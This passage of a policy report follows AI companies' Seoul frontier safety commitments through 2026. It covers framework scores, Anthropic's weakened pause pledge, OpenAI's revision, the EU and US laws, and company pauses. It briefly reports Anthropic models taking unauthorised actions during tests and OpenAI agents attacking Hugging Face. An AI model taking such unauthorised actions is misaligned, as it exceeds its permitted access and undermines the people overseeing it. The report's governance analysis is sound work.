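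The total was still twelve in March 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund counted Anthropic and eleven other companies with such frameworks. One of the eight companies that had not published a framework may have done so since then.

### What the frameworks contain

The most demanding Seoul commitment was to stop developing or deploying a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the company's threshold. METR recorded which companies' frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and which set conditions for halting development. The table combines the two lists.

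| Conditions for halting, December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework on severe risks in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

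All twenty signatories had promised in Seoul to stop development and deployment if necessary, but only six had written down conditions for stopping both. Meta, whose wording was among the clearest, wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Cohere's framework is mainly about other harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

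Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set none. That is not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text in AGORA also allows thresholds based on risk estimates, safeguards or how people will use the model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each company's score on each criterion with supporting quotations and reasons.

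Frameworks score well on the criteria if they set specific if-then rules in advance. For a model that might be able to guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen, a good framework would state which test result counts as dangerous, how reliably the safeguards must then block requests for such help, and that the company will pause if the safeguards fall short. It would also explain why that level of protection keeps the risk tolerable. An outsider could then check the company's decision against the rule.

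None of the frameworks came close to this standard. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. All twelve scored under 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most left important steps, including pauses, to the company's discretion. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

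These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison between AI companies is more useful. A developer that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes publicly.

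### Why a framework does not show compliance

A framework records what a company intends to do. To check whether the company did it, an outsider would need to know the test results, the safeguards in place at the time, and the reasoning behind each decision to proceed. Companies choose how much of this to publish.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without these techniques, a company can overlook, without meaning to, that a model has crossed its threshold. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders had little means of checking that judgement.

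Thresholds are also hard to apply. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The company conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two honest assessors could have read the same evidence and disagreed about whether the stricter rules applied. Even so, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was more than its policy required.

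### The study of the White House commitments

No study has scored all the Seoul signatories on their conduct. The nearest equivalent covers eight earlier commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models, and scores sixteen companies on each.

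A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and anything published after 31 December 2024 did not count.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may encourage companies to disclose more, but the members also have the most prominent models and the staff to write long safety documents, and the study cannot separate these explanations for their scores.

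Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. Together, the sixteen companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, earned none.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised the White House that they would secure their weights. They had not promised to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. But most companies published almost nothing that would help a government check whether they had kept the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they had been fulfilled, and suggest a public report six months after signing.

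The study is indirect evidence about the Seoul commitments. It scores what companies disclosed rather than what they did, and it covers different promises, which do not require companies to set risk thresholds or to stop. Ten of its sixteen companies also signed in Seoul, and the subjects overlap. In addition to the eight numbered paragraphs, the Seoul signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices, including outside testing, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and protection of unreleased weights, all of which Wang and colleagues scored.

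### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic dropped a central promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, four days after the summit closed. Other developers were likely to notice because Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and scored highest in SaferAI's assessment.

Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. This commitment was close to what it had promised in Seoul.

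The pledge had an exception from the start. The original 2023 policy allowed for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its own safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers assumed the pledge was firmer than it was.

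Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for all developers, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

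The promise to delay a model still applies in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
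- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

These cases leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and a careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic has no comfortable lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither case applies. It could proceed if it explained its reasoning in a published Risk Report. If it relied heavily on the argument that rivals were just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, would also have to approve the report.

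Anthropic has left itself free to continue in a close race with careless competitors, which is when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and describe how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for reducing risk, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

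### The company's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have moved slowly, and that a company cannot build some of the protections it once envisaged on its own. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

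METR's count partly supports the first argument, since most of the Seoul signatories never wrote down conditions for both kinds of halt. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its pledge before any competitor had forced it to choose between stopping and keeping up.

Williams and Freund object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, releasing such a model would have been a public scandal, and a pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will probably not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

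Even so, they were fairly favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could have been ruinously expensive. This is the best argument for the new policy, but it assumes that the company will be more candid when an admission has smaller consequences. That candour will have to show in the Risk Reports, and Anthropic is required to commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted.

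The company has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, which METR's *Published company policies* listed as current in November 2026, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not cover. This is weaker than a promise to pause, but the changes to the Trust's role do improve oversight.

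Anthropic also reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it completed one roadmap goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and compared it with the work of outside researchers whom it pays for such discoveries. This work is useful and suggests that the goals influence what the company does, although Anthropic itself decided that it had met the goal.

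There is no evidence that the New Delhi summit caused any of this. The announcement does not mention the summit. The wording of the goal on finding weaknesses dates from 19 February, the day Dario Amodei spoke there, so Anthropic had drafted at least part of the new system before the event ended. Anthropic cites a political shift towards competitiveness and growth, which was visible in New Delhi but was at least a year old by then.

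### How OpenAI's revision compares

OpenAI had rewritten its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier. The first version, from December 2023, graded models on a four-step scale and allowed release only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, dated 15 April 2025 in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical.

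According to the excerpts that METR reproduces, a model counts as High if it could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model poses a new kind of threat, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. It requires safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

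OpenAI therefore kept a rule about its own models that applies whether or not it leads the field, but the company itself judges what is sufficient under that rule. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

Both companies thus made allowance for careless competitors. OpenAI has a duty by default to hold the model back but may relax it, whereas Anthropic now has no general duty to do so and accepts one only in particular circumstances. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could lead the whole industry to lower its standards, since each company could cite the others.

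### Pauses in 2026

Within months of dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It did so because of two incidents, disclosed in late July, in which its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

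The incidents also exposed a weakness in the February rewrite. Williams and Freund had noted that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations. Hacking had never been a full category in the policy, only a capability the company was watching. Five months after the rewrite, it led to the pause.

OpenAI had first paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI does rewrite its safety rules, the 2025 wording on High and Critical models may not last.

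Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to do research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that investors do not always punish caution, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

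These pauses show that a developer can stop for a while without going out of business, which is relevant to the claim that unilateral restraint is unrealistic. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and the pauses don't show that either company kept its Seoul promise, which was tied to thresholds set in advance. The summer pauses were reactions to accidents, and Amodei described the six-week delay in training as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger.

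In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still argues that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He argues that careful companies can raise standards across the industry by example, since rivals compete for the same staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company leading such a race also encourages everyone else to go faster, and that the best current practice is still "woefully inadequate". The framework scores are consistent with his second point, but his first is harder to test because nobody knows how fast the other developers would have moved without Anthropic.

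### Laws that now contain similar duties

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose, so these duties no longer rest only on companies' promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

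The code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments in several respects. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes duties to identify, assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life. Signatories also commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which METR (2025) reads as going beyond existing best practice. They send the framework to the EU's AI Office to show how they manage risk, but the public does not necessarily get the whole document.

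Measure 4.2 contains the provision closest to the Seoul promise to stop. Signatories must base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies still draw up their own tiers, but they must justify them to a regulator, which the Seoul text did not require.

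The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. IBM and Mistral never published the framework they had promised in Seoul, but they will have to give the AI Office something similar if they develop models in the Act's highest risk category.

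California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Publishing a framework had been voluntary for these companies until the act took effect in January 2026, the month before the New Delhi summit.

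The law also allows a company to be fined for breaking its own rules, by up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one violation. The fine would be trivial for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.3 trillion in late November, but a formal finding that it had broken its own safety policy might do more damage.

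The state can enforce only what a company puts in its framework, so the company takes on less legal risk if its promises are vague or if it never promises to stop. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so promises in the policy are not automatically enforceable under the framework.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks, according to Anthropic. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that already complies in California may need to do little more to comply in New York.

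### The accord and the evaluators

Anthropic also voluntarily committed in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month, the news agency ANI reported. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

This goes well beyond the Seoul text, in which companies promised only to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part. An on-site evaluator could see a failed test before the company decided what to publish about it. How much that helps will depend on whether evaluators can speak publicly without the company's permission and whether anyone is required to consider their findings.

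On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NDTV Profit named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had also signed in Seoul. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and nobody can enforce it in court. Like paragraph VI of the Seoul text, it deals mostly with who supervises safety within a company. Press accounts describe no threshold at which a company must stop.

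In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would go further: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can act alone.

### Where two of the Seoul duties stand

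The table follows two duties to late 2026. The entries for individual frameworks use METR's count of December 2025, updated for Anthropic's change.

| Status | Publish a safety framework | Halt if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Large frontier developers in California, and in New York from January 2027. The EU requires the most advanced developers to manage severe risks; those that sign the code give their framework to the regulator. | No general legal duty in the Seoul wording. Signatories of the EU code must base decisions on whether risk is acceptable. California can enforce a promise to halt only if it is in the company's legal framework. |
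| Voluntary | Seoul signatories too small, or with models too weak, for these laws | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for development and deployment; Amazon, Naver and xAI for deployment; Magic and Nvidia for development |
| Reduced | IBM and Samsung, which published partial documents | Anthropic, which promises to delay only in two cases |
| Gone, or never put into practice | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI published nothing | Cohere has no such condition in its framework, and METR found no framework on severe risks from eight others |

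The largest developers now have a firmer duty to publish their safety frameworks, but the companies that ignored this duty from the start still have not published theirs. Laws in California and New York may not apply to a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, and nobody has the power under the Seoul text to demand that developer's overdue framework.

The duty to halt is less secure, and it has become confusing for Anthropic, which is subject to two different tests. Its own policy allows it to release a dangerous model if it believes the benefits justify the risk and its rivals are no better. As a signatory of the EU code, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. These tests could conflict. Anthropic might consider a release worthwhile because a competitor's model was worse, while the AI Office still considered the risk too high. In that case, the AI Office's interpretation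 of the Act would matter more than the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul.
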